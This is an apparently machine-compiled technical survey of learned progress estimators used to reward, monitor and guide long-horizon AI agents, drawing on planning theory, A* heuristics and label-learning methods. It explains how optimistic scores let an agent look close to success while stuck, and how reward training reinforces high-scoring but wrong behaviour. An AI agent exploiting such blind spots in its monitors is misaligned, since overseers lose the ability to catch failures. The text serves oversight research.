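# Learned progress estimators as oversight signals for long-horizon AI agents

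## Long tasks, late outcomes and the estimate of remaining distance

A progress estimator is a trained model that examines an unfinished task and scores how close it is to success. Researchers build these models for AI agents, which pursue a task through many actions in an environment. An agent might be a language model that repairs software by running commands, or a robot that folds laundry. The outcome is usually known only at the end, when the program passes its tests or the shirt is folded, and by then the agent may have worked for hours. Until then, developers can use a progress estimate in place of the outcome. They use it to reward an agent during training, to choose among its possible courses of action, and to alert a person when a run goes wrong.

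Programs in automated planning, the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal, have used estimates of remaining distance to guide their search for more than half a century. An old puzzle from that field shows that an agent following such an estimate can move away from its goal while its score improves. Anyone who relies on the same score for oversight would then mistake this for progress.

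### What one signal at the end leaves out

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions from start to completion. Its survey of 1,547 papers on language-model agents found that a single reward in training, or a single pass/fail check in evaluation, carries less information as the horizon grows. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that one attempt by an agent runs from 10 to more than 100 turns, each consisting of a model call and a response from the environment. The average was about 64 turns in one software-repair set-up. If the only reward comes at the end and a wrong command at turn 3 ruins the attempt, dozens of sound actions afterwards receive the same penalty as the mistake.

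Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, has the agent attempt the same task several times. Each attempt receives an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes every action in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can ignore partial progress, using a request to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off all other alarms. One attempt reads the list of alarms and declares the job done. Another moves the wake-up alarm and switches off the gym alarm, but leaves the work alarm on. Both fail, so both receive a reward of zero. If every attempt in the group fails, all advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the task in that update. If another attempt succeeds, these two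 receive the same negative advantage, even though one completed part of the task. Within any single attempt, a turn that changes an alarm also gets the same credit as a turn that only reads the list.

Groups of attempts without a success are common on hard tasks. An agent that succeeds with probability p fails all G attempts in a group with probability (1 − p)^G. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TEV* that this wastes 66% of groups of eight at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01. They put the success rate of untrained open models on long tasks at roughly one in ten or lower.

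The chance of success, p, falls quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has n parts and the agent completes each part with probability q once the parts it depends on are done. The chance of finishing the whole task is then q^n. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under this assumption, the training update's signal-to-noise ratio shrinks in proportion to q^(n/2) when the only reward is for final success. With q = 0.9, the chance of success is 35% for ten parts and about one in 38,000 for a hundred, and the signal-to-noise ratio is roughly a hundred times lower for the longer task. Real subtasks are not equally hard or independent, and agents can often retry, so the formula describes a general trend and does not predict the result of any particular task.

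Collecting more attempts helps with rarity, but it helps less with identifying which actions mattered, because good and bad actions mix within a run. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searches for an answer over many steps. Its failed runs can include searches that found the right evidence, and its successful runs can include searches that contributed nothing. Zhang adds a small example in which no number of records could show which action is better. A hidden coin toss determines which of two actions the agent takes, and every recorded run succeeds. Action 1 is better if the runs that used it would have failed with action 0, while the other runs would have succeeded either way. Action 0 is better if the reverse is true. The records are identical in both cases, and Zhang shows that telling them apart requires restoring the situation before the choice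 and trying the other action.

An overseer who waits for the outcome has the same difficulty finding the mistake, and learns of it only after the agent has acted on it.

### States, policies and two kinds of distance

A *state* is the situation at one point in a task, including any history needed to judge it. The history matters because agents seldom observe everything. For example, a model that operates a phone reads its tools' replies, not the phone's entire memory. A *policy*, written π, is the rule, usually a trained model, by which an agent chooses its next action. The *goal test* decides whether a finished task counts as a success; in the alarm example, it is a few short programs that inspect the settings. When the result of the goal test is the only signal and arrives only at the end, researchers call it a *sparse outcome*.

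Two exact quantities describe how far a state is from success. The *cost-to-go*, written h\*(s), is the lowest total cost of any sequence of actions that leads from state s to the goal, where cost is often the number of steps. If no such sequence exists, the state is a *dead end* and h\*(s) is infinite. The *value function*, written V^π(s), is the expected reward from following policy π from s onward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for delay, V^π(s) is the probability that π succeeds from s.

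The cost-to-go depends only on the task, while the value function also depends on the agent that continues it. A clumsy robot may be one step from the goal (h\* = 1) and still be unlikely to take that step correctly.

Nobody can compute either quantity exactly for a large real task. A *progress estimator* is a learned model that scores how close an unfinished task is to success. Its score approximates one of these quantities or something related.

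### A puzzle with three blocks

The running example has three blocks, A, B and C, and is small enough to compute everything by hand. At the start, A and B are on the table and C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent may move one block at a time. The block must be clear, meaning nothing is on top of it, and the agent may put it on the table or on another clear block.

The puzzle comes from work on HACKER, a program that wrote and improved its own problem-solving procedures. Sussman built HACKER at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described it in *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973). Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, recounts that HACKER classed the puzzle as an anomalous situation, and people now call it the Sussman anomaly. It caused trouble for planners that worked on the parts of a goal one after the other. STRIPS, a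 well-known planner of the time, took C off A and put A on B, then had to take A off again to put B on C, and finally put A back on B. This took five actions. The shortest plan takes three, because it moves C to the table and then puts B on C before putting A on B.

One estimate of the remaining distance is the number of goal relations that do not yet hold. Here there are two, "A on B" and "B on C".

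| State | Estimate (unmet goal relations) | True distance in moves (h\*) |
|---|---|---|
| Start: C on A, B on the table | 2 | 3 |
| B on C on A | 1 | 4 |
| All three blocks on the table | 2 | 2 |
| B on C, A on the table | 1 | 1 |

The tower B on C on A is twice as far from the goal as three loose blocks are, although it looks nearer because one of the two required relations already holds. The block that must end up on top is at the bottom, so the agent has to take off B, then C, and then build the goal tower from scratch.

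Three moves are legal at the start: C to the table, C onto B, and B onto C. Moving B onto C is the only one that lowers the estimate, and also the only one that raises the true distance. An agent that always makes the move with the lowest resulting estimate puts B on C. Its only legal move is then to put B back on the table, which returns it to the start, so it repeats these two moves forever and never finishes the task.

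The estimate goes wrong because of what it counts, not because the puzzle is hard. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, proved that finding the shortest plan for stacking blocks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. But they traced the difficulty to a different situation, which they call deadlock, and showed that without deadlocks a simple step-by-step strategy finds a shortest plan even when goals interfere as they do here.

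A current method also counts met and unmet conditions. Ma and colleagues run a task's acceptance checks after every turn and define progress as the fraction that pass, excluding any check that already passes at the start. For the blocks, with one check for each relation, their formula gives 0 at the start and one half for the tower with A at the bottom.

### Three quantities called progress

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, reviewed 114 models that score robot behaviour and found that "reward" was used for outputs that measure different things. "Progress" is ambiguous in the same way. Another survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), groups together methods that predict a success probability from one image and methods that estimate a percentage from a video.

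Remaining distance can mean the number of steps left. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a model for household and factory robots to predict the number of steps to success, scaled by the task's longest duration so that the value rises from −1 to 0 at completion. *LeanProgress* (2025) predicts how many steps remain in a mathematical proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every inference. These estimates resemble the cost-to-go but do not equal it, because a model trained on recorded runs learns how long those runs took, including detours, and the shortest route may be much shorter.

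Progress can also mean the chance of success. *AgentPRM* (2025) trains a model to score each action of a language-model agent by the probability of eventual success after it. This is again a value function, and it depends on the policy in the same way. Two models that estimate this probability can still differ in quality. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares a separately trained success-probability model with the value function that an ordinary training algorithm learns from sparse outcomes. Robot policies learned better from the separate model.

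The third meaning is percentage complete, the share of the work that is finished. One version is the fraction of acceptance checks passed. Hu and colleagues use a finer measure, a weighted score between 0 and 1 that compares the agent's files with the known correct result of each stage. Programs with access to the right answers compute both scores, so neither is a learned estimator, but many learned estimators are meant to produce the same kind of number.

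A setback affects the percentage complete, the steps remaining and the chance of success differently. Suppose a robot drops a cup that it had already placed on a shelf, and the cup survives. The percentage complete falls at once, and the steps remaining rise by however many it takes to pick the cup up again. The chance of success may hardly change if the robot recovers well from drops, but may fall sharply if it does not. The measures differ even more for the tower B on C on A, which is 50% complete and four moves from the goal. A competent planner is certain to succeed from there, but a policy that never breaks a goal relation once it holds is certain to fail, because the only legal move takes B off C.

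### Reward, monitor and guide

When the estimate serves as a reward, the agent is trained to raise it. Of the three uses, this places the greatest demands on the estimator. Over many thousands of attempts, training reinforces behaviour that scores well, as readily when the score is wrong as when the work is good. Liang and colleagues argue that the more strongly a use optimises the score, the more faithful the score has to be. Safe supervision by reward therefore requires the estimator to be accurate in the states the agent learns to reach, which may look nothing like the estimator's training data. The score must also fall when the agent undoes or spoils earlier work. In the puzzle, an agent rewarded for each drop in the count gets some reward for putting B on C too early and none for clearing C away, which is the step it needs. Different reward schemes lessen or worsen this problem.

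A monitor alerts a person or program that can stop the run, without changing the policy. Timing matters most for this use. The score has to drop soon after things go wrong, while someone can still act, but not so often on good runs that people stop paying attention. The choice among the three meanings also matters, because the chance of success shows whether this agent can repair a setback, while percentage complete does not. A monitor should also be able to report that it cannot judge. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on videos of real robots, and none of them signalled when the camera view needed to judge the task was missing.

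Chen and colleagues warn that if the signals that train agents and the signals that evaluate them rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress, they will share the same errors. Using one estimator for both training and evaluation carries this risk. If the agent earned a reward for stacking B on C too early, the monitor would also show it doing well.

A search program can use the estimate to rank unfinished options and explore the promising ones first. *LeanProgress* does this with predicted remaining steps, which help determine which partial proof to extend. For search, a sensible order among the options matters more than exact values, and some mistakes are tolerable because the program can go back. A program that keeps its alternatives in memory will try putting block B on block C, find that the only continuation leads back to the start, and turn to moving C to the table. It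 wastes one step of exploration, and it still uses the goal test to decide what counts as a solution. That safety depends on exploring in a simulation or a proof checker, where discarding a branch has no lasting effects. An agent that makes the same mistake with real blocks needs five moves instead of three, and one that has deleted a file or sent a message may be unable to undo it.

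## What planning theory guarantees about distance estimates

A search program can use an inaccurate estimate of the remaining distance and still find the shortest route to a goal. Computer scientists proved this in the 1960s, and later work established how much extra searching different errors cause. The proof holds no matter how much the estimate understates the distance. But it depends on how the program uses the estimate, so the guarantee does not apply to an overseer who uses the estimate without the rest of the program.

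### How A\* searches

Planning researchers call an estimate of the cost-to-go a *heuristic* and write it h. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced the search algorithm A\* and illustrated it with the shortest road route between two cities, using the straight-line distance to the destination as the heuristic. This estimate is never too high because no road can be shorter than the straight line. A heuristic is *admissible* if it never exceeds the true cost-to-go h\*, so that h(s) ≤ h\*(s) at every state s.

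A\* also records g(s), the cost of the cheapest route it has found so far from the start to s. The sum f(s) = g(s) + h(s) estimates the cost of a whole solution that passes through s. The program maintains a list of *open* states, which it has reached but not yet explored further, and proceeds as follows:

1. Put the start on the open list.
2. Take the open state with the lowest f, preferring a goal state if there is a tie.
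3. If this state passes the goal test, stop and return the route to it.
4. Otherwise *expand* the state: mark it closed, generate every state one move away, and put the new ones on the open list. If a move reaches a known state more cheaply than before, record the cheaper route, and reopen the state if it was closed. Go back to step 2.

A\* applies the goal test when it removes a state from the open list, not when it first generates that state. It may find a suboptimal route to the goal early, but it doesn't accept that route while any open state has a lower f.

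If h is admissible, A\* returns a cheapest route. Let C\* be the cost of a cheapest route from start to goal. Until A\* stops, the open list always contains a state n on this route that A\* has reached at the lowest possible cost. At the outset, n is the start itself. Later, n is the state just after the furthest one on the route that A\* has expanded at its lowest cost, since that expansion put n on the open list at its lowest cost too. Because g(n) is exact and h(n) is no more than the true remaining distance, f(n) ≤ C\*. If A\* has also found a route to the goal that costs more than C\*, the goal's f is above C\*, so A\* expands n first and cannot stop with the costlier route.

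A\* also cannot run forever if each state allows finitely many moves and every move costs at least some fixed positive amount. Any state far enough from the start has a g that alone exceeds C\*, and A\* never expands such a state while n is waiting.

### Estimates that are too high

This argument fails if the estimate is too high. Suppose the shortest route to a city is 10 km long and passes through junction X after 4 km, leaving 6 km to go. Another route, which avoids X, is 12 km long. If the estimate at X is 6 km or less, f(X) is at most 10 km, and A\* explores X before it accepts the other route. If the estimate at X is 9 km, f(X) is 13 km, and A\* can return the 12 km route while X is still on the open list.

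The loss has a limit. Suppose that h is at most (1 + ε)h\* at every state along one cheapest route. For the open state n on that route,

f(n) = g(n) + h(n) ≤ g(n) + (1 + ε)h\*(n) ≤ (1 + ε)C\*.

A\* takes n before any goal state that costs more than (1 + ε)C\*, so its solution costs at most (1 + ε) times the optimum. In the road example, the estimate of 9 is 1.5 times the true cost of 6. If no other estimate on that route is too high by a larger factor, the solution costs at most 15. The condition only has to hold on that route, because an overestimate elsewhere only delays a state that A\* did not need.

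Programmers often overestimate on purpose. Weighted A\* multiplies an admissible heuristic by a factor w greater than 1, which draws the search towards states that look close to the goal. Hansen and Zhou explain in *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2007) that this usually finds a solution much faster, and that the solution is within a factor of w of optimal. Their own algorithm keeps searching after the first solution. It uses the inflated heuristic, or any other inadmissible one, only to choose which state to examine next. It uses a separate admissible heuristic to rule out states that cannot lead to a better solution and to decide when the search can end. Hansen and Zhou prove that the last solution found is optimal. An unreliable score can therefore guide the work safely if something more reliable decides when it is finished.

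### Consistency and the cost of doing without it

Admissibility is a condition on each state separately. *Consistency* is a condition on neighbouring states. If a move from x to y costs c(x, y), a consistent heuristic satisfies

h(x) ≤ c(x, y) + h(y),

and is zero at the goal. In other words, a move never lowers the estimate by more than it costs. Adding these inequalities along a cheapest route from x to the goal gives h(x) ≤ h\*(x), so every consistent heuristic is admissible.

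An admissible heuristic can be inconsistent. Hart and colleagues describe one that uses the straight-line distance to the goal for half of the cities and the number 1 for the others. It gives 8 at one city and 1 at another city 6 units away. Neither estimate exceeds the true remaining distance, but they are inconsistent because if at least 8 units remain from the first city, at least 2 must remain from the second.

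With a consistent heuristic, f never decreases along a path, so when A\* expands a state, it has already found an optimal path there and never needs to expand that state again. Hart and colleagues also proved that, apart from ties, A\* with such a heuristic expands no more states than any other algorithm that guarantees an optimal solution using the same information.

An admissible but inconsistent heuristic still leads A\* to a shortest path, but A\* may expand some states more than once. *Inconsistent heuristics in theory and practice* (Felner, Zahavi and colleagues, 2011) gives a small example. The move from the start to state b has length 1, the move from the start to state c has length 3, and the move from b to c has length 1. The goal lies 5 beyond c. The heuristic is 6 at b and 1 at c. A\* expands c first, because its distance from the start plus its heuristic is 3 + 1 = 4, compared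 with 1 + 6 = 7 for b. When A\* later expands b, it finds a path to c of length 2 and has to expand c again.

Martelli proved in 1977 that such repetition can grow exponentially. In a family of specially built graphs, each additional state roughly doubles the number of expansions. On the six-state graph, A\* makes 16 expansions, eight of them of the same state.

For decades this result gave inconsistent heuristics a bad reputation, but Felner and colleagues showed that exponential repetition requires heuristic values and solution costs that grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Whenever A\* reopens a state, it has found a route to it that costs less by at least Δ, the greatest common divisor of the move costs. If A\* reopens a state k times, the first route it found must therefore have cost at least kΔ more than the best one. A\* would have explored that higher-cost route first only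 if some heuristic value on the best route was at least as large as the difference. In general, if A\* makes M expansions of N distinct states, with M greater than N, some heuristic value is at least Δ⌈(M − N)/N⌉. If every move costs 1, as when cost means the number of steps, the bound becomes M ≤ N². Martelli had also devised a variant of A\* that stays within order N² on every graph, and *Iterative Budgeted Exponential Search* (2019) improves on that worst case.

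Inconsistency can even help the search. Suppose a state has an estimate of 2, one of its neighbours has an estimate of 5, and each move costs 1 in either direction. If both estimates are admissible, the state must be at least 4 from the goal, since otherwise that neighbour would be closer than 5. By the same reasoning, every other neighbour must be at least 3 away. *Bidirectional pathmax* makes these corrections during the search by passing high estimates from state to state and subtracting the cost of each move.

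Felner and colleagues tested inconsistent heuristics on TopSpin, a puzzle in which the player sorts 17 numbered tokens on a ring by reversing four at a time. They had 17 equally good ways to look up an estimate in a table. Using the same one at every state gives a consistent heuristic, and the search generated an average of 40 million states per puzzle over 1,000 puzzles. Picking one at random for each state makes the heuristic inconsistent, and the average fell to 1.6 million. Adding bidirectional pathmax reduced it to about 564,000. A consistent heuristic that is much too low at one state must also be low at the neighbouring states, so the search can spend a long time in a region that wrongly looks promising. An inconsistent heuristic can shorten that search because it may return a high value at a neighbouring state, which shows that the low estimate was wrong.

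These searches used a memory-saving relative of A\* that repeats expansions anyway. *A\* Search with Inconsistent Heuristics* (Zhang, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2009) tested A\* itself on maps from computer games. On the longest routes, A\* with an inconsistent heuristic made about 74,000 expansions, of which 57,000 were repeats. Bidirectional pathmax between immediate neighbours reduced the total to about 17,000. Taking the highest of all the available estimates at every state resulted in about 9,000.

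For a learned estimator, a drop larger than the cost of the move is evidence that at least one of the scores before and after the move is wrong. If the estimator is admissible, the lower score is wrong and pathmax can repair it. If it isn't admissible, the drop alone doesn't show which score is wrong, and pathmax might spread an overestimate to neighbours whose scores were correct.

Limiting how much h drops on each move also limits how much it can overestimate. Dinh and Dinh (2013), in *Inconsistency and Accuracy of Heuristics with A\* Search*, proved that if h is zero at the goal, and no move along an optimal route from x lowers h by more than ω times the move's cost, then h(x) ≤ ωh\*(x). When this bound holds with ω = 1 + ε, A\* finds a solution that costs at most 1 + ε times the optimum.

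### The block puzzle under A\*

In the three-block puzzle, the estimate is the number of goal relations that do not yet hold, and every move costs 1. A move puts one block in a new place, so it can create at most one of the relations "A on B" and "B on C". The estimate therefore never falls by more than 1 per move, and it is zero at the goal, so it is consistent and therefore also admissible.

A greedy agent, which always moves to the neighbouring state with the lowest count, still loops between the start state and the tower B on C on A. A\* uses the same count and runs as follows.

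| State A\* takes from the open list | g | h | f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: C on A, B on the table | 0 | 2 | 2 | Three possible moves |
| B on C on A | 1 | 1 | 2 | The only move leads back to the start |
| All three blocks on the table | 1 | 2 | 3 | One of the moves puts B on C |
| B on C, A on the table | 2 | 1 | 3 | One of the moves reaches the goal |
| Goal: A on B on C | 3 | 0 | 3 | Passes the goal test |

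A\* expands the same bad tower once, then continues with other states. Two other states also have an f of 3, so unlucky tie-breaking could add up to two more expansions. A\* returns the three-move plan either way.

Both theorems hold here, even though the count ranks the two states in the wrong order. It estimates a distance of 1 for the bad tower and 2 for the three loose blocks, but the true distances are 4 and 2. Admissibility only prevents an estimate from exceeding the true distance, so a state far from the goal can have an estimate as low as zero. Consistency limits how much the estimate can fall from one state to the next, but the estimate can still fall when the true distance rises.

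Misranking comes from unequal errors. The heuristic's error at a state s is e(s) = h\*(s) − h(s), the amount by which the heuristic is too low. If x is further from the goal than y, it will still look closer when e(x) − e(y) is greater than h\*(x) − h\*(y). The errors for the bad tower and the loose blocks are 3 and 0, a difference of 3, while their true distances differ by only 2. If the count had been too low by 3 everywhere, it would have ranked these states correctly.

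*Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* (2023) argues on this basis that the order of states matters more than precise distances. In its experiments on eight planning problems, heuristics trained to rank states always did better than those trained to predict distance. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) shows why with an example of a heuristic that is exactly right at every state of its training plan. This heuristic has zero training loss, but it can misrank the states one move off the plan, which a greedy search has to choose among.

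### Local minima and dead ends

The tower B on C on A is a *local minimum* of the count because its only neighbour has a higher count, so an agent that accepts only moves that lower the count can never leave it. The nearest state with a lower count is the goal, four moves away, and the route there passes through two states with a count of 2.

A better heuristic can remove such a trap. Many planners estimate distance by solving an easier version of the task in which actions have no negative effects, so anything that becomes true stays true. The length of the shortest solution to this easier task is an admissible heuristic called h⁺. In the block puzzle, h⁺ is 3 at the start, 3 at the bad tower and 2 with all three blocks on the table. The bad tower gets a higher estimate from h⁺ than from the count because even in the easier task the agent must take B off C and C off A before it can move A.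 A greedy agent using h⁺ would move C to the table first and solve the puzzle in three moves.

In *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, Hoffmann (2005) examined how often h⁺ is this well behaved, with proofs for 30 standard planning domains. The study covers local minima and *benches*, which are regions where all states have the same estimate and the heuristic cannot guide the search. In 12 of the domains, a search can escape from every local minimum and bench within a fixed number of steps, however large the task. A simple method is therefore fast in these domains. It moves to an adjacent state with a lower estimate if there is one, and otherwise searches outwards until it finds one. These results describe an ideal case, because exact h⁺ is NP-hard to compute and planners use approximations.

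Dead ends are more serious. Suppose block B has glue on its underside and bonds permanently to the first block it lands on. The three-move plan still works, but B on C on A is now a dead end, because nothing can separate B from C to free A. The true distance there is infinite, so every finite estimate is admissible, and the count of 1 still satisfies both conditions. A\* still discards the tower after one expansion, but an agent with real blocks has permanently failed the task after a single move that improved its score.

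In the glued puzzle, h⁺ detects the dead end because even the easier task has no solution from that tower. Hoffmann proved that h⁺ detects every dead end in 24 of the 30 domains, but it can miss some in the other six. The approximation of h⁺ in FF, a leading planner of the time, detects the same dead ends. These proofs rely on a complete written description of what each action does. A progress estimator trained on recordings of robots or software agents has no such description, so nobody can give the same guarantee for it.

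### When an estimate is almost perfect

Making a heuristic more accurate helps A\* less than one would expect. Helmert and Röger (2008), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, studied heuristics that equal the true distance minus a small constant c, or zero if that is negative. For the harder planning domains in their study, a fast algorithm for computing such a heuristic would imply P = NP, so few real heuristics can be this accurate.

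In the Gripper test domain, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With 16 balls, the shortest plan has 47 steps, and there are about ten million reachable states. If the heuristic's estimate is always exactly one step too low, A\* must expand more than five million of these states. If the estimate is always three steps too low, A\* must expand all but 34.

The robot can carry the balls in almost any order, so about half of all reachable states lie on some shortest plan. At each of these states f is 46, and A\* has to expand them all to rule out a 46-step solution. Pohl's 1977 proof that a constant error leads to only a linear number of expansions assumes a single goal state and only one route to each state. Helmert and Röger point out that standard planning tasks violate the second assumption throughout. They found the same exponential growth in block stacking. When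 the heuristic is one step too low, A\* needs at least 17,045 expansions to plan how to move the top block of a ten-block tower to the bottom, and about 103 million for a fifteen-block tower.

Most of this effort goes into proving that no shorter plan exists. Planners that accept any valid plan solve all 20 Gripper tasks in milliseconds, while the best optimal planners of the day solved at most eight. A greedy agent would also do well with a heuristic that is always one step too low. Subtracting one from every estimate preserves the order of the states, except that states one step from the goal score zero, as the goal does, and the goal test tells those apart. But the same agent fails on the block puzzle with a count that is never more than 3 too low. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether an estimate is safe to follow, which depends on whether some states look much better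 than they should compared with their neighbours.

### The safe direction of error reverses

A heuristic that assigns zero to every state is both admissible and consistent. Hart and colleagues recommend it when nothing is known about the problem. A\* then explores states in order of their distance from the start and still finds a shortest path to the goal. But as a progress estimate, the same heuristic rates every state as finished. An overseer who relied on it would never raise an alarm and would accept the work before the agent had started.

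A\* can tolerate this much optimism because of protections outside the heuristic. It ranks states by f, the estimate plus the length of the path so far. If the estimate along a branch stays at "one step left" for a hundred steps, f rises by a hundred and A\* turns to other branches, which the open list has kept available. A\* also stops only at a state that passes an exact goal test, whatever the estimate there. An overseer who acts on the score alone has none of these protections. A score of "one step left" looks equally good after a hundred steps, the agent has already acted on its choices and may be unable to go back, and a score of "finished" may be all that anyone checks.

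Without these protections, optimism is the more dangerous error. If the estimator is too pessimistic, the overseer interrupts a sound run or withholds a reward the agent deserved, but a person who investigates the alarm can discover the mistake. An overly optimistic estimate raises no alarm, so nobody has a reason to investigate. The worst case is a *falsely close state*, which the estimator rates as near success although the true remaining distance is long or infinite. Admissibility is the wrong guarantee for this kind of overseer because it rules out pessimism but places no limit on falsely close states.

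Overestimating the distance can also mislead an agent that follows the score. If an estimator rated the three loose blocks as ten moves from the goal, the agent would avoid the only first move that leads to a solution. But overestimates block the agent only if they affect every good route, while underestimating the distance from a single reachable state can be enough to trap it.

An overseer can restore part of the protection by adding the steps already taken to the estimate, as A\* does. In the block puzzle the sum starts at 2. When the greedy agent puts B on C too early, the sum stays at 2, because the added step offsets the newly met relation. The sum rises to 4 when the agent moves B back, and by 2 with every further round. The overseer can therefore detect the loop on the second move, but not the mistake that began it. The correct first move, putting C on the table, raises the sum to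 3, so it looks worse than the wrong one.

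## How progress estimators are learned and what they measure

When no written rules describe what each action does, developers usually train a progress estimator on recorded states. Each state needs a label for how close it was to success. The true distance is unknown, so developers calculate a proxy from the recordings, and the estimator learns the proxy along with its errors.

### A distance learned backwards from the goal

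An early system learned the planner's own quantity, the cost-to-go. DeepCubeA, described in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search* (2019), trained a neural network J to estimate how many moves separate a scrambled cube from the solved one. The label for a state s is

y(s) = min over moves of [1 + J(s′)],

where s′ is the state after the move, and the label for the solved cube is 0. At first the network's scores mean nothing, so only the states one move from the goal get reliable labels. *Towards Learning Rubik's Cube with N-tuple-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how the estimates improve for those states first and then for states further away. With a search program using the estimates, DeepCubeA solved every test cube and found a shortest solution 60.3% of the time.

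If a table stored a separate value for every state, repeating this update would converge to the true cost-to-go. But the cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states, too many to store, and *A\* Search Without Expansions* (2021) notes that convergence is no longer guaranteed when a neural network replaces the table. Taking the minimum also tends to make the labels too low, because when the neighbouring states' estimates have random errors, the smallest is more likely to be an underestimate.

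The formula takes the best available move, so the result does not depend on how any particular agent behaves. Using the formula requires a program that can compute the outcome of every move from any state. Developers rarely have such a program for an agent that works on websites or with real objects, so they use recordings of what some person or policy did.

### Time left in successful runs

The easiest progress labels to obtain come from elapsed time. In a successful run of T steps, the state after t steps gets the label t/T if the estimator predicts percentage complete, or T − t if it predicts steps left. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* describes time order as the most common source of automatic labels for robots. These labels require nothing beyond the demonstrations, but they assume that later states are always closer to completion.

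The three-block puzzle shows how this can go wrong. Suppose nine demonstrators solve it in three moves, and a tenth takes five because they first build the tower B on C on A and then take B off again. The tower appears once, after one of five moves, so its label is 20%. The starting position appears eleven times, ten times with a label of 0% and once with 40%, when the tenth demonstrator returns to it. An estimator that learns the average label gives the start about 4% and the tower 20%, although the tower is further from the goal, because the percentage of elapsed time rises with every move, including moves away from the goal. If the label is the number of steps left, the averages are about 3.2 for the start and 4 for the tower, which correctly places the tower further from the goal.

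Speed also distorts these labels. A robot may spend half of a run lining up a plug and then insert it in a second. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026) criticises time-based labels for this reason and uses the proportion of steps completed instead. Other methods, such as the web-agent system MiRA, use milestones. Counting steps removes the effect of speed but gives easy and hard steps equal weight.

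An estimator trained only on successful demonstrations also gets no examples of runs that should score low near their end. Developers add artificial failures by cutting recordings short, playing them backwards or pairing them with the wrong instruction. The survey warns that physically implausible failures can leave artefacts in the data. An estimator could then learn to recognise the editing instead of the failure.

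### Success rates of sampled continuations

Another way to label a state is to let an agent continue from it several times and count the successes:

V̂(s) = (number of successful continuations) / N.

This Monte Carlo estimate of the value function is correct on average for the policy that produced the continuations, but it is noisy. With 16 continuations and a true success probability of 50%, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points, which is larger than the effect of most single actions.

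The method also requires a lot of computation. For the software-repair agent that averaged 64 turns per attempt, running 16 continuations from every turn would take about 32,000 extra turns to label one attempt. Each continuation also has to start from exactly the same situation, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that nobody can restore that situation once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file. The method is therefore often least practical for the tasks that most need step-by-step evaluation.

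Researchers first used these labels widely for mathematical reasoning, where the "state" is a partly written solution. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the labels are less accurate for early steps, where more remains uncertain, and that a continuation can reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) objects that the labels change with the policy that writes the continuations, although the correctness of a step should not. A strong model may repair an error, so that the faulty step gets a good label. This is a defect in a measure of step correctness, but an estimate of whether a particular agent will finish should account for that agent's ability to repair errors.

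Many systems simplify the count and label a step 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. If the true chance of success is p, a step with N continuations gets a label of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 16 continuations, a step that leaves a 20% chance of success gets a label of 1 about 97% of the time, and even a step that leaves a 5% chance gets one more than half the time. A mistake that cuts the chance from 90% to 20% therefore rarely changes the label.

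Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, use a related label for language-model agents. They build a tree of attempts and work backwards from the results:

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, r is the immediate reward, and γ is a discount of at most 1 on later rewards. The maximum is over the next actions a′ in the tree. If four continuations score 1, 0, 0 and 0, their average is 0.25, but this formula gives 1 when γ is 1. To limit computation, the program branches only in roughly the first three to five steps and stops expanding branches that end with no reward.

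The label depends on how many branches the program searched, since adding branches can raise the maximum but never lower it. It suits a search program that can return to the best branch, but is too optimistic for an overseer watching an agent that gets one attempt.

### Learning from later scores

Temporal-difference learning avoids sampling new continuations. It labels a state with the immediate reward plus the estimator's own score for the next state in the recording:

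y_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}).

With a sparse outcome, every reward before the end is zero. The final result corrects the score of the last state, which then corrects the score of the state before it, and so on gradually back through the run. One recorded run is enough, and no earlier state has to be restored. The bias arises because the estimator labels its own training data. If it wrongly gives the tower B on C on A a score of 0.9, the state before the tower also gets a label close to 0.9. The error remains until enough outcomes have corrected the tower's score.

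*AgentPRM* applies this approach to language-model agents. (Choudhury built a separate system with the same name.) It uses a process reward model, which scores the steps of a task and not only the result. The paper argues that an action on a website is not clearly correct or incorrect, because a wrong click is harmless if the back button works. The model is trained on two quantities, called promise and progress.

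Promise is Q^π(s, a), the expected final reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. Progress is the advantage, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), which compares the action with what the policy would achieve on average from the same state. In these tasks an action always has the same effect and only the final step earns a reward. The value of the current state therefore equals the promise of the action that led to it, and progress becomes a simple difference:

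A_t = Q_t − Q_{t−1}.

If M_t is the model's score after step t and Q̂_t is the label, the training loss averages this sum over the recorded steps:

½(M_t − Q̂_t)² + β[(M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1})]².

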